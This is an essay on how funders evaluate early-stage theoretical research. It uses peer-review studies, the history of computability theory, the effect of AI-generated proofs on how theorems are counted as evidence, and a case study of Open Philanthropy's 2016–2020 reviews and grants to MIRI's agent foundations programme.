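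Insiders can follow the work but share its assumptions. The close experts in the experiment were harsh, but they came from a large institution and did not know whose proposals they were reading. In a field of a dozen theorists, by contrast, reviewers will recognise each other's work even without names, and they all benefit if funders think well of the field. Outsiders are more independent but lack context. Joseph Doob, for example, judged Shannon's paper by a mathematician's standards of rigour. A large funder had to choose between insiders and outsiders when it commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers.

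Asking the field to choose its own experts doesn't help much. A funder could collect nominations and give more weight to those from people who are often nominated themselves, much as search engines rank web pages. But if one school of thought has eight members, another has four, and everyone nominates their own colleagues, the larger school will supply all the top experts.

Review works better when different people are asked different questions. Any mathematician in the right area can check a proof, and someone from a neighbouring subject such as economics or logic can usually tell whether the result is already known there. It is harder to judge whether a definition captures what people were confused about. The best judge of that is probably someone who knows the programme well but thinks it is mistaken, since they understand the context and have no loyalty to the programme. Such people are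 scarce, and most have no reason to spend weeks on work they don't believe in.

### Better reviews

Wang and colleagues' preferred remedy is to use reviewers from adjacent fields, because novel work gets much of its recognition in those fields. But in the medical school experiment, reviewers whose expertise was further from the topic scored everything higher, and there was no clear evidence that they penalised novelty less, although the estimate was imprecise. So a funder who uses outside reviewers should compare their scores only with those of other outsiders.

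Changes to the review procedure seem to help a little. In the Norwegian data, reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members, while experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms. Li and Agha's data offer some support for letting a funder's own staff overrule reviewers. About 1% of the grants were funded despite scores worse than 50, and these did better than expected from their scores. Staff presumably made such exceptions only when they had a strong reason.

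In a paid adversarial review, the funder would pay a knowledgeable critic a few weeks' salary to look for a counterexample, a hidden assumption or an earlier version of the main result, and the group would then reply in writing. The evidence that this works is indirect. Attacks worked very well in cryptography, where anyone could verify a break, and in the medical experiment the experts closest to the topic gave lower scores, probably because they found more problems. A critic paid to find fault will always find something, so the funder should pay the same fee whatever the verdict, with a bonus only for errors the group accepts.

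Funders can also ask reviewers to record forecasts, such as the probability that someone outside the group will use a new definition in a proof within three years. Forecasts are easier to check than vague praise, but it will take a long time to identify the good forecasters. Distinguishing a reviewer who picks the better of two projects 54% of the time from one who is guessing would take about 600 comparisons. For a reviewer who is right 65% of the time, about 45 would be enough, which is still more than most small fields can supply in a decade. Forecasts are more useful for testing the researchers' own claims. If a group gives a 70% chance to each of ten results that it expects within two years and obtains only two, the funder has evidence that the group is overconfident, even without knowing which reviewers are best.

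## What signs of progress appear before any application?

Review scores and citations record how other people react to a theory, but an evaluator can also look for signs of progress in the work itself. A productive programme usually shows several of these signs before anyone applies it. A weak programme can appear to show all of them, though some are much harder to fake than others. The theory of computation showed nearly all of these signs by 1937.

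### How three definitions of computation met

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method, a calculation a person could do by rote, that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Anyone who found such a method could answer by writing it down. But proving that none exists means ruling out every possible method, and nobody could do that without a precise definition of "effective method".

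One early candidate for a definition was the primitive recursive functions, which people build up from counting by simple repetition. All of them are computable, but they leave some computable functions out. Number the recipes for such functions 1, 2, 3 and so on, let $f_n$ be the function that recipe $n$ describes, and define

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

Anyone can calculate $g$, but it differs from every $f_n$ at the input $n$, so it is not on the list.

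By 1936 there were three better candidates. Alonzo Church had the λ-calculus, a notation for calculating by substituting expressions into one another. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, had the general recursive functions, whose values follow from a set of equations. Alan Turing had his idealised machine. Church's student Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that the λ-calculus and Gödel's equations define the same functions, and Turing proved in 1937 that his machines compute the same functions.

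The agreement among the three definitions of computability was impressive because they started from such different ideas. If each had missed some computable functions, there was little reason for all three to miss the same ones. Gödel, however, had rejected Church's proposal in about 1934, and learning that it matched his own definition didn't change his mind.

Turing's "On Computable Numbers" explained why its definition of computability left nothing out. Turing started from a person calculating on squared paper, and argued that this person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a few squares at a glance, and be in only finitely many states of mind. Every calculation therefore breaks down into steps simple enough for a machine. The proofs that Turing's definition was equivalent to lambda-definability and general recursiveness showed only that all three covered the same functions.

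The definition had also survived an attempt to refute it. Kleene later recalled that when Church proposed the definition, Kleene tried to refute it with the diagonal argument that works against primitive recursion, failed, and became a supporter overnight. The argument fails because some recipes in the λ-calculus never finish. If recipe $n$ runs forever on the input $n$, then $f_n(n) + 1$ has no value and there is no contradiction. To repair the argument, Kleene would have needed a list of exactly the recipes that always finish, and no effective method can produce one.

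Mathematicians could test Church's and Turing's definitions of computability without running an experiment, by checking them against methods accumulated over centuries, such as long division and Euclid's way of finding a common divisor. Any of these could have been a counterexample, but none was. Church and Turing then each used their definitions to prove that there is no general method, as Hilbert had asked for, to decide whether a statement in first-order logic is provable.

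### Why most concepts are not so neat

Altair hopes for something similar in agent foundations, but computation had advantages that other concepts may lack. Mathematicians already agreed about nearly every example of it, while people who study agents disagree about whether a thermostat is one. Computability also hardly depends on the details of the machine, since adding tape, speed or a supply of coin tosses does not enlarge the set of computable functions.

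Even concepts closely related to computability depend more on how they are defined. Whether a machine can compute something *quickly* seems to depend on the machine, since a quantum computer could factor large numbers fast and nobody knows how to do so on an ordinary one. Randomness is an intermediate case. We can call an infinite sequence of coin tosses random if it passes every statistical test a computer could apply, if no program can compress it, or if no betting strategy can win unlimited money on it. These definitions can be made precise in a way that makes them equivalent, but if the betting strategies are limited slightly more, the last definition picks out a different set of sequences.

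An everyday word may cover several concepts. Someone who asks whether a thermostat has a goal may want to know whether it corrects disturbances, or whether it contains some representation of its target temperature. A thermostat could easily do one without the other. If a research group still has no single definition of a goal after ten years, the group may be weak, or there may be no single definition to find. The group deserves credit if it can show which concepts the word covers and which of them matters for which purpose.

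### Telling real signs from imitations

**Definitions that coincide** are evidence of a real distinction only if the groups that proposed them could have disagreed. An evaluator can check whether the groups had read each other's drafts, and whether any earlier candidate definitions turned out not to be equivalent. This sign is easy to fake by writing one idea in two notations. In the toy case, a group could define a system with a goal as one that maximises some reward, then as one that minimises some cost, and prove the two equivalent by setting the cost to minus the reward. Both definitions would still count rocks as systems with goals.

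Agreement between AI systems should also count for less. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture, open since the 1970s, on the same day in November 2026. What the systems have in common doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct. But if two systems trained on much the same papers propose the same definition of a goal, they may only be repeating a way of thinking common in those papers.

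One sign of progress is that people can now state and settle an old confusion. Hilbert's question is the model, because people had asked it before the theory existed and could recognise the answer. To check for this sign, an evaluator can find the question in something written before the programme began and ask an outsider whether the new result answers it. Researchers can fake the sign by quietly replacing the old question with one they can answer. In Altair and Elizabeth's dialogue, Elizabeth adds a related sign, a single solution to problems that people had thought were separate. Plate tectonics, for instance, explained both mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor.

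One early sign of progress is a result that surprises the theory's own authors. If a theory yields only what its authors built into it, its theorems are weak evidence that it describes anything else. Church designed the λ-calculus as part of a foundation for logic that turned out to be inconsistent. He had nearly convinced himself that the notation could not even express subtracting one from a number when Kleene found a way to do it in 1932. The λ-calculus turned out to be able to express every computation, though nobody had designed it to. Anyone can claim to have been surprised, so the evaluator needs a forecast that the authors wrote down before they had the result.

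A good impossibility result saves other researchers from wasting years on an approach that can't work. After Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a statement of first-order logic is provable, logicians stopped looking for one and asked which restricted classes of statements have such a method. Altair thinks, without much confidence, that chaos theory works the same way. In his view, it does little to improve predictions but shows which systems people can hope to predict, which is why nobody tries to forecast the weather a year ahead.

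An impossibility theorem can be correct and still worth little if its assumptions are so strong that it excludes only approaches nobody was trying. The theorem behind Merkle and Hellman's cipher, that the subset sum problem is NP-complete, was correct, but it concerned harder lists of numbers than the ones they used. The evaluator should ask who was working on the approach the theorem excludes, and whether they have stopped.

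One sign of progress is a complete solution to a simple case. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that there is a method for deciding whether any statement about whole numbers is true, as long as the statement uses addition but not multiplication. Church's work implied that no such method exists once multiplication is added, so the two results together show where the difficulty arises. A solved case is much less informative if the research group has simplified the difficulty away, for example by studying agents that can never be wrong about their surroundings when the question was how agents cope with error. The group should be able to name the hard feature that its simple case keeps.

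One sign of progress is that open problems become narrower. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. By 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had shown that no such method exists if a single polynomial equation can describe a quantity that grows roughly exponentially. The problem was still open, but finding such an equation would now settle it. Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970.

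The logician Georg Kreisel, who reviewed the 1961 paper by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, thought its connection with Hilbert's tenth problem was superficial. He was wrong, and would have misled an evaluator who relied on his opinion. Davis, Putnam and Robinson had proved that an answer to a smaller question would settle Hilbert's problem, and an evaluator can ask for a proof of this kind. Without one, narrowing a problem is easy to fake, since every group can find a smaller problem near the one it can't solve.

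**Reuse outside the programme.** When people with no stake in a theory rely on it in their own work, that is some evidence that it is useful. But the number of users is not enough, since catastrophe theory had plenty in 1976. The test is whether the outsiders' proof or program would still work without the borrowed idea. Groups can also create this sign artificially by writing joint papers with friends or giving them small grants.

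AI systems have recently provided a new kind of evidence that an idea is useful beyond the problems it was developed for. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from Roman Sauer, a mathematician who had a favourite trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". An AI system has no social reason to use a colleague's idea, so this is in one way better evidence than a citation from a colleague. A funder could run a small experiment by giving an AI system outside problems with and without a programme's latest definitions, to see whether they help. This would work only for definitions too recent for the system to have learned already.

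### Counting theorems when proofs are cheap

A hard theorem used to be decent evidence that the programme behind it was productive. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) writes that anyone who proved one could assume, with some exceptions, that direction and significance would follow. He thinks AI has made that assumption unreliable.

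*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, most of them full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, the price per result was between about $1,000 and $11,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The theorems that a young field proves about its own new definitions are usually much easier than these problems.

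The number of ordinary papers has grown too. In August, Uriel Feige (2026) noted in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI systems were producing more and more papers almost entirely by themselves, at a level comparable to the major conferences in theoretical computer science. One of those conferences, STOC, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 its committee limited every author to five papers, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. The public list then showed 1,665. The field may well be learning faster, but the number of papers doesn't show how much faster.

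Counting solved problems is only somewhat safer. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the status changed only because someone found or checked the old solution. Erdős had also stated some problems so loosely that Bloom had to work out which version made sense. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers must clarify nearly every problem in this way before they can solve it.

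A little arithmetic shows how much evidence a theorem now provides. Seeing a sign multiplies the odds that a programme is good by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{sign} \mid \text{good programme})}{\Pr(\text{sign} \mid \text{poor programme})}.$$

As AI makes proofs available to everyone, a hard theorem must become weaker evidence that a programme is good, because good and poor programmes become almost equally likely to prove one. In an invented example, 60% of good programmes and 20% of poor ones used to prove a hard theorem within three years. If a programme had a 20% chance of being good beforehand, a theorem would raise that chance to 43%. If AI lifts the two rates to 95% and 90%, the same theorem raises it only to 21%.

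### What is still scarce

Terence Tao says in *Math 2.0* (2026) that mathematics has moved from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and that solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable goals. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a Dutch draft plan, describes those goals as insight, new concepts and maps of the subject that others can use.

A proof can settle a question before people understand why the answer is true. One of OpenAI's 372 results is a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first impressions on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction bizarre, and she still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

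This was possible only because someone had stated the conjecture exactly and researchers had agreed for years that it mattered. A pre-paradigmatic field has few questions like that. Finding the right definitions has always been its bottleneck, so making proofs easier to produce speeds up the part of the work that limited its progress least.

Braverman argues that mathematicians give theorems their significance, that machines can't decide what matters to us, and that "moving the goalposts" is therefore part of the job. That seems right for pure mathematics, which people may reasonably pursue for insight or joy, but it is less convincing for a programme that exists to answer a question about the world. Researchers who want to know which AI systems have goals, for example, can't make a definition useful by agreeing to value it.

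Several proposals would reward work that is still scarce. Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit a paper only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. This makes sense for a hiring committee, but a funder mainly wants the question answered and has less reason to care whether a person or an AI answered it. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants academic credit for what he calls "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit people have received for proofs.

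Others want to test whether authors understand their own work. STOC now requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. AI may help with the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to do the talking, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. An author could still rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for, and theory faculty favour them in a statement quoted by Lance Fortnow (2026) in *How Will We Judge?*. The statement advises hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to probe, perhaps in a blackboard talk, how well the candidate understands them.

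Such tests can identify people who don't understand their own papers, but they can't show that the papers matter. For example, the group that proved the rock theorem four more times could explain all four proofs.

Anyone who proposes a definition can now ask an AI system to look for absurd examples that satisfy it, or for a proof that everything does. The argument about rocks takes a few lines, and a good system would probably find it within minutes. An evaluator can therefore reasonably ask to see the results of such a search, even though a group could be forgiven for missing this kind of flaw ten years ago.

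### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Once a sign of progress becomes a target, poor programmes learn to produce it, which raises the denominator of the ratio above. Good programmes may also spend time producing the sign instead of working on the question.

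This can happen without anyone cheating. Coding theorists sincerely believed in minimum distance, even as pursuing it led them away from Shannon's limit. The trouble with counting papers also predates AI. Fortnow describes years in which researchers wrote the smallest papers a conference would accept, for committees that counted papers, and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality ahead of quantity.

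A sign of progress stays reliable after researchers start aiming for it if faking it is about as hard as doing the real work, or if someone who would like it to fail checks it. Proofs that solving a narrow problem would settle the original one meet this standard well, provided that somebody outside the programme wrote down the original question first. Matching definitions from rival groups are also reliable, because rivals gain nothing by pretending to agree, at least until a funder starts paying for agreement. Use of the programme's work by outsiders is a reliable sign if the evaluator looks for cases instead of accepting the group's own list.

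Surprise alone is a poor target, because a group can make any success look surprising by forecasting that everything will fail. If the funder also scores the accuracy of the forecasts, this strategy lowers the group's score. Simple cases and impossibility results are the easiest signs of progress to game, because a group paid by the number it proves can now have an AI system prove as many as it likes.

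Limiting how much work counts also helps. Sophie Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees and funders already judge applicants on about three papers that the applicants choose, and that these applicants care only about their best three. They still have a target, but a mediocre fourth paper no longer helps them reach it. A funder could do the same at renewal by asking a programme for its three best results from the past five years and reading nothing else.

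### Questions to put to a programme

An evaluator can go through these questions with the researchers in an afternoon, then spend a few days checking the answers with outsiders. No single answer in the last column is enough to judge a programme unproductive, and researchers in a programme's first two years may have to give several of them.

| Question | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
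| What question did people ask before you started that you can now answer or state exactly? | An old question in its original words, and an outsider who accepts the answer | A question that only the group has ever asked |
| Which of your definitions have you given up, and why? | A named counterexample, and a new definition that handles it | None, or changes that only make proofs easier |
| Has anyone reached an equivalent definition independently? | A rival with different starting assumptions | A co-author, or the same idea in new notation |
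| What result did you expect to go the other way? | A dated forecast that turned out wrong | A surprise that nobody recorded beforehand |
| What have you shown can't work, and who stopped trying it? | People who changed course | An approach that nobody was pursuing |
| What is the simplest case you have solved, and what makes it hard? | A difficulty that the full problem shares | A case without the original difficulty |
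| What is the smallest open problem that would settle the main one? | A precise problem, with a proof of the connection | A list of "future directions" |
| Who outside the group would have to redo their work if your theory were wrong? | Names the evaluator can call | People who cite the theory but don't rely on it |

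## What happened when a funder evaluated MIRI's theoretical research?

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI's research on agent foundations was making progress. It published its reasoning and many of the expert reviews, and MIRI published its replies and some forecasts it had made beforehand. This is an unusually full record of how a funder judged pure theory, and we can now compare some of the judgements with what happened later.

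### The 2016 review

MIRI was founded in 2000 but had done full-time technical research only since 2013, and its budget had reached about $2 million a year. It was not part of academia, and Open Philanthropy knew few people who clearly had the background to judge its work. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for more people like them. This also excluded older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisors, might have worked on.

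One of the five results was about reflection, meaning how a program can check proofs about programs very similar to itself. This is difficult because Gödel proved that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. The other four results were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute.

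Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and one graduate student to judge how novel, difficult and significant MIRI's results were as computer science. Four technical advisors who worked on AI and took its risks seriously (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) also judged whether the work would make AI safer. Two of these advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

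The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors thought all of it together was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would do substantially better. They also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

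The comparison with a graduate student measures output and depends on judgements of difficulty, which varied a lot. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two outside opinions of a paper on predicting the results of slow computations. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and then a month or two to write a correct proof. The reviewer of the paper on reflection estimated that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately.

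Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote before the reviews that the ideas that eventually matter would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. Turing's definition of computation is an example that supports his view, but trivial ideas also look simple, so a funder can't count simplicity in a theory's favour.

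Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, and thought a case could be made for any amount from zero up to that. Its reasons for giving anything were only partly about the theory, and included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, noting that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about them. He may have understood the work better than the others or shared more of MIRI's assumptions, and the review gave no way to tell which.

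### MIRI's forecasts

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had told Open Philanthropy in advance how he expected the reviews to go. He published these forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews (bad / so-so / good) | What reviewers said |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone that few people could have reached |
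| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Seems sound, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" (slow computations) | 35% / 57% / 8% | Adds little; gaps in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

The reviews went roughly as Soares expected, with two exceptions. He was too pessimistic about the paper about reflection. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer could not confirm the main proof in "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted the clarifications it needed.

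MIRI also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews are only weak evidence about MIRI's progress. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a funder starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time without progress and 80% of the time with it, a bad review lowers the funder's estimate only to 46%. If they would be unimpressed only 40% of the time with progress, the estimate falls to 30%.

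A group that had made no progress could make the same prediction, so a funder can't simply accept it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the review, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers. Soares later said that he and the funder had misunderstood each other. He had meant that the papers alone were weak evidence even for the internal advisors, but Open Philanthropy thought he meant only the outsiders.

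### What the reviewers could not see

Soares regarded "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships. For instance, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even when nobody knows whether either is true. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to learn from patterns, such as each digit of π turning up about equally often. Soares did not find either paper very interesting alone, but the simple methods for achieving the two aims seemed incompatible, and that interested him. However, Open Philanthropy had sent the papers out for separate review.

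In a sceptical review of "Inductive Coherence", one internal advisor remarked that MIRI's trouble reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper and might lead to something more exciting. MIRI (2016) wrote that the two papers had already led directly to logical induction, a result the outside reviewers did not see. One of those reviewers predicted that the methods in "Asymptotic Convergence" would not lead to significant future work.

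Logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. For example, the claim that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is 7 is either true or false, so standard probability theory gives it a probability of 0 or 1. But nobody can calculate that digit, so a sensible estimate is 1/10. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors require that no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If shares in "this digit is 7" kept selling for 20 cents across many such digits, a trader could sell one each time and gain 10 cents on average, so the price has to approach 10 cents. If a statement and its negation together kept costing less than $1, a trader could keep buying both at a profit. The same requirement therefore makes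 the prices both statistically and logically sensible. It resembles Ramsey's argument about bets, but limits the bettors' computing power. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet the requirement, though theirs is far too slow to use.

This was clear progress on logical uncertainty because it reconciled two aims that had seemed to conflict. Dewey concentrated on a separate question, whether solving logical uncertainty would make AI safer.

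### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers most of agent foundations. He reconstructed the argument for it as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
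3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So researchers should work out that account first.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The obvious precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but inspiration was much less than MIRI promised. He also thought that if the research were very promising, more AI researchers, especially those who took the risks seriously, would have strongly advocated it.

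Because of these two doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that they had done little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that another approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, was more promising. If this worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

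Soares replied that basic theory helps with many kinds of failure at once, much as Bayesian ideas have helped machine learning. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

Dewey gave the best argument against his own view. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. If philosophers could overlook good work from MIRI for those reasons, so could AI researchers, and his second doubt would be much weaker.

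Dewey answered that he had independent evidence only in the philosophical case, mainly from talking to a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously. He also trusted his technical advisors to see past the social barriers. This is a fair answer, but if a few careful readers could persuade him to set aside the philosophy profession's reaction, a few equally careful readers of MIRI's mathematics should have been able to change his mind too.

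A 10% chance of being very helpful is not low for research on a problem this important. Dewey wanted the work to continue on a large enough scale to show whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. Its advisors' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a big grant would look like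 a special endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the area.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use, and was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. The grant totalled more than the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against giving a year earlier.

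This follows the logic of pursuit-worthiness, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. Suppose each outstanding researcher has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about a mediocre theory. A single enthusiastic review is then quite strong evidence if Open Philanthropy asked only one researcher. If it asked twelve, there was a 46% chance that at least one would be enthusiastic even if the theory was mediocre.

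In 2018 a philosopher of science who studies how to judge promising research publicly objected to the grant. It was more than double a European Research Council starting grant, which she said normally pays for a team of five over five years, yet Open Philanthropy had justified it in a few paragraphs. When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. She wanted an open call for proposals, a panel of experts, and payment in stages as the researchers met milestones. She also wanted funders to look at publication records, and noted that she knew of no journal that had published the logical induction paper.

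People who defended the grant made several replies:

- Peer-reviewed conferences matter at least as much as journals in computer science, and one had published part of the logical induction paper in 2017.
- Open Philanthropy openly makes risky grants in the hope of a few large successes, and MIRI exists partly to free researchers from pressure to publish.
- The field was so new that no suitable class of experts existed.
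- An open call would have encouraged existing groups to relabel what they were already doing.

She answered that a field without a paradigm still has standards. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and she agreed that he was far too confident in it. But she thought they could have seen in 1912 that it was worth pursuing, because it offered clear lines of research.

Her case for a panel is weak. Open Philanthropy had in effect used one in 2016, and that panel judged two papers unimportant after MIRI had already turned them into something better. Her complaint about secrecy is much stronger. If the reviewer had allowed it, Open Philanthropy could have published an anonymous version of the review, as it had with many earlier reviews. Other experts could then have checked whether the reviewer's enthusiasm was about the mathematics or about its relevance to AI, which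 was the point in dispute.

### What MIRI did next

In early 2017, before the large grant, MIRI had moved much of its effort to new, more engineering-heavy research directions. The reviewer had praised logical induction, but Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on research the reviewer had never assessed.

Open Philanthropy followed this with its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million, in April 2020, according to Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site. That December, Soares announced that the research directions MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" (*MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, 2020). He was describing this newer work, though people sometimes take the announcement as a verdict on agent foundations. Of the research MIRI published that year, the work it found most interesting was close to its older agenda. This included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames,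 a way of describing how an agent's choices and its environment jointly determine what happens, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex for them to model exactly.

In early 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. At the end of June, it parted ways with Garrabrant and the rest of its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's leaders had considered sponsoring the team as an independent group, but a MIRI employee explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it.

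Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the immediate effects in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the decision, and then to grant and job applications, and by August he had secured no funding. A network formed to support several former members obtained only fairly small grants, and most of them had to apply for money individually. Others continued related work on infra-Bayesianism outside MIRI, and *ALTER Israel 2024 mid year update* (2024) expressed high hopes for a new British government funding stream.

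In 2026, small groups such as Dovetail and researchers with their own grants still work on agent foundations. More money is available for alignment theory than in 2016, but these researchers compete for it with people taking other approaches. MIRI spent about $7 million in 2025, mostly on communications and policy, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research.

### How the judgements look now

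The advisors' conditional forecast has held up well so far. They gave deep learning until 2036 to produce transformative AI, and after ten years deep-learning systems have already proved the Unique Games Conjecture and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Companies align these systems mainly by training them on human feedback and written principles, which is close to the approach Dewey preferred. Nobody designs them from axioms of ideal reasoning. The advisors were not neutral, though, since Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, a leading deep-learning company.

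MIRI's leaders eventually came to hold a view close to this forecast. In a poll in late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, and its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in that time. Soares had already agreed in 2016 that people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first systems smarter than humans, but he disagreed with the advisors about how dangerous that would be. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. MIRI's research clearly did not do so, although MIRI had only a few million dollars a year to spend.

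However, agent foundations is not necessarily useless just because AI companies do not use it. Their ignoring it is not evidence against MIRI's argument that building powerful AI without such a theory would probably end in disaster. If the companies' systems turn out to be safe, the advisors will have been right about what matters most, but after a disaster it would still be hard to tell whether better theory would have prevented it.

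The fate of MIRI's team is also weak evidence about whether its theory was any good. MIRI closed the team largely because it thought time was short, and a correct theory can still come too late to be useful. Most of the successful theories in the earlier table also had no application for more than ten years. We also don't know what the four to six extra researchers would have found if Open Philanthropy had made the larger grant in 2016. People close to the work still value it. A MIRI employee, speaking personally during the organisation's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. But Kuhn would expect a programme's insiders to say this whether or not outsiders had learned anything.

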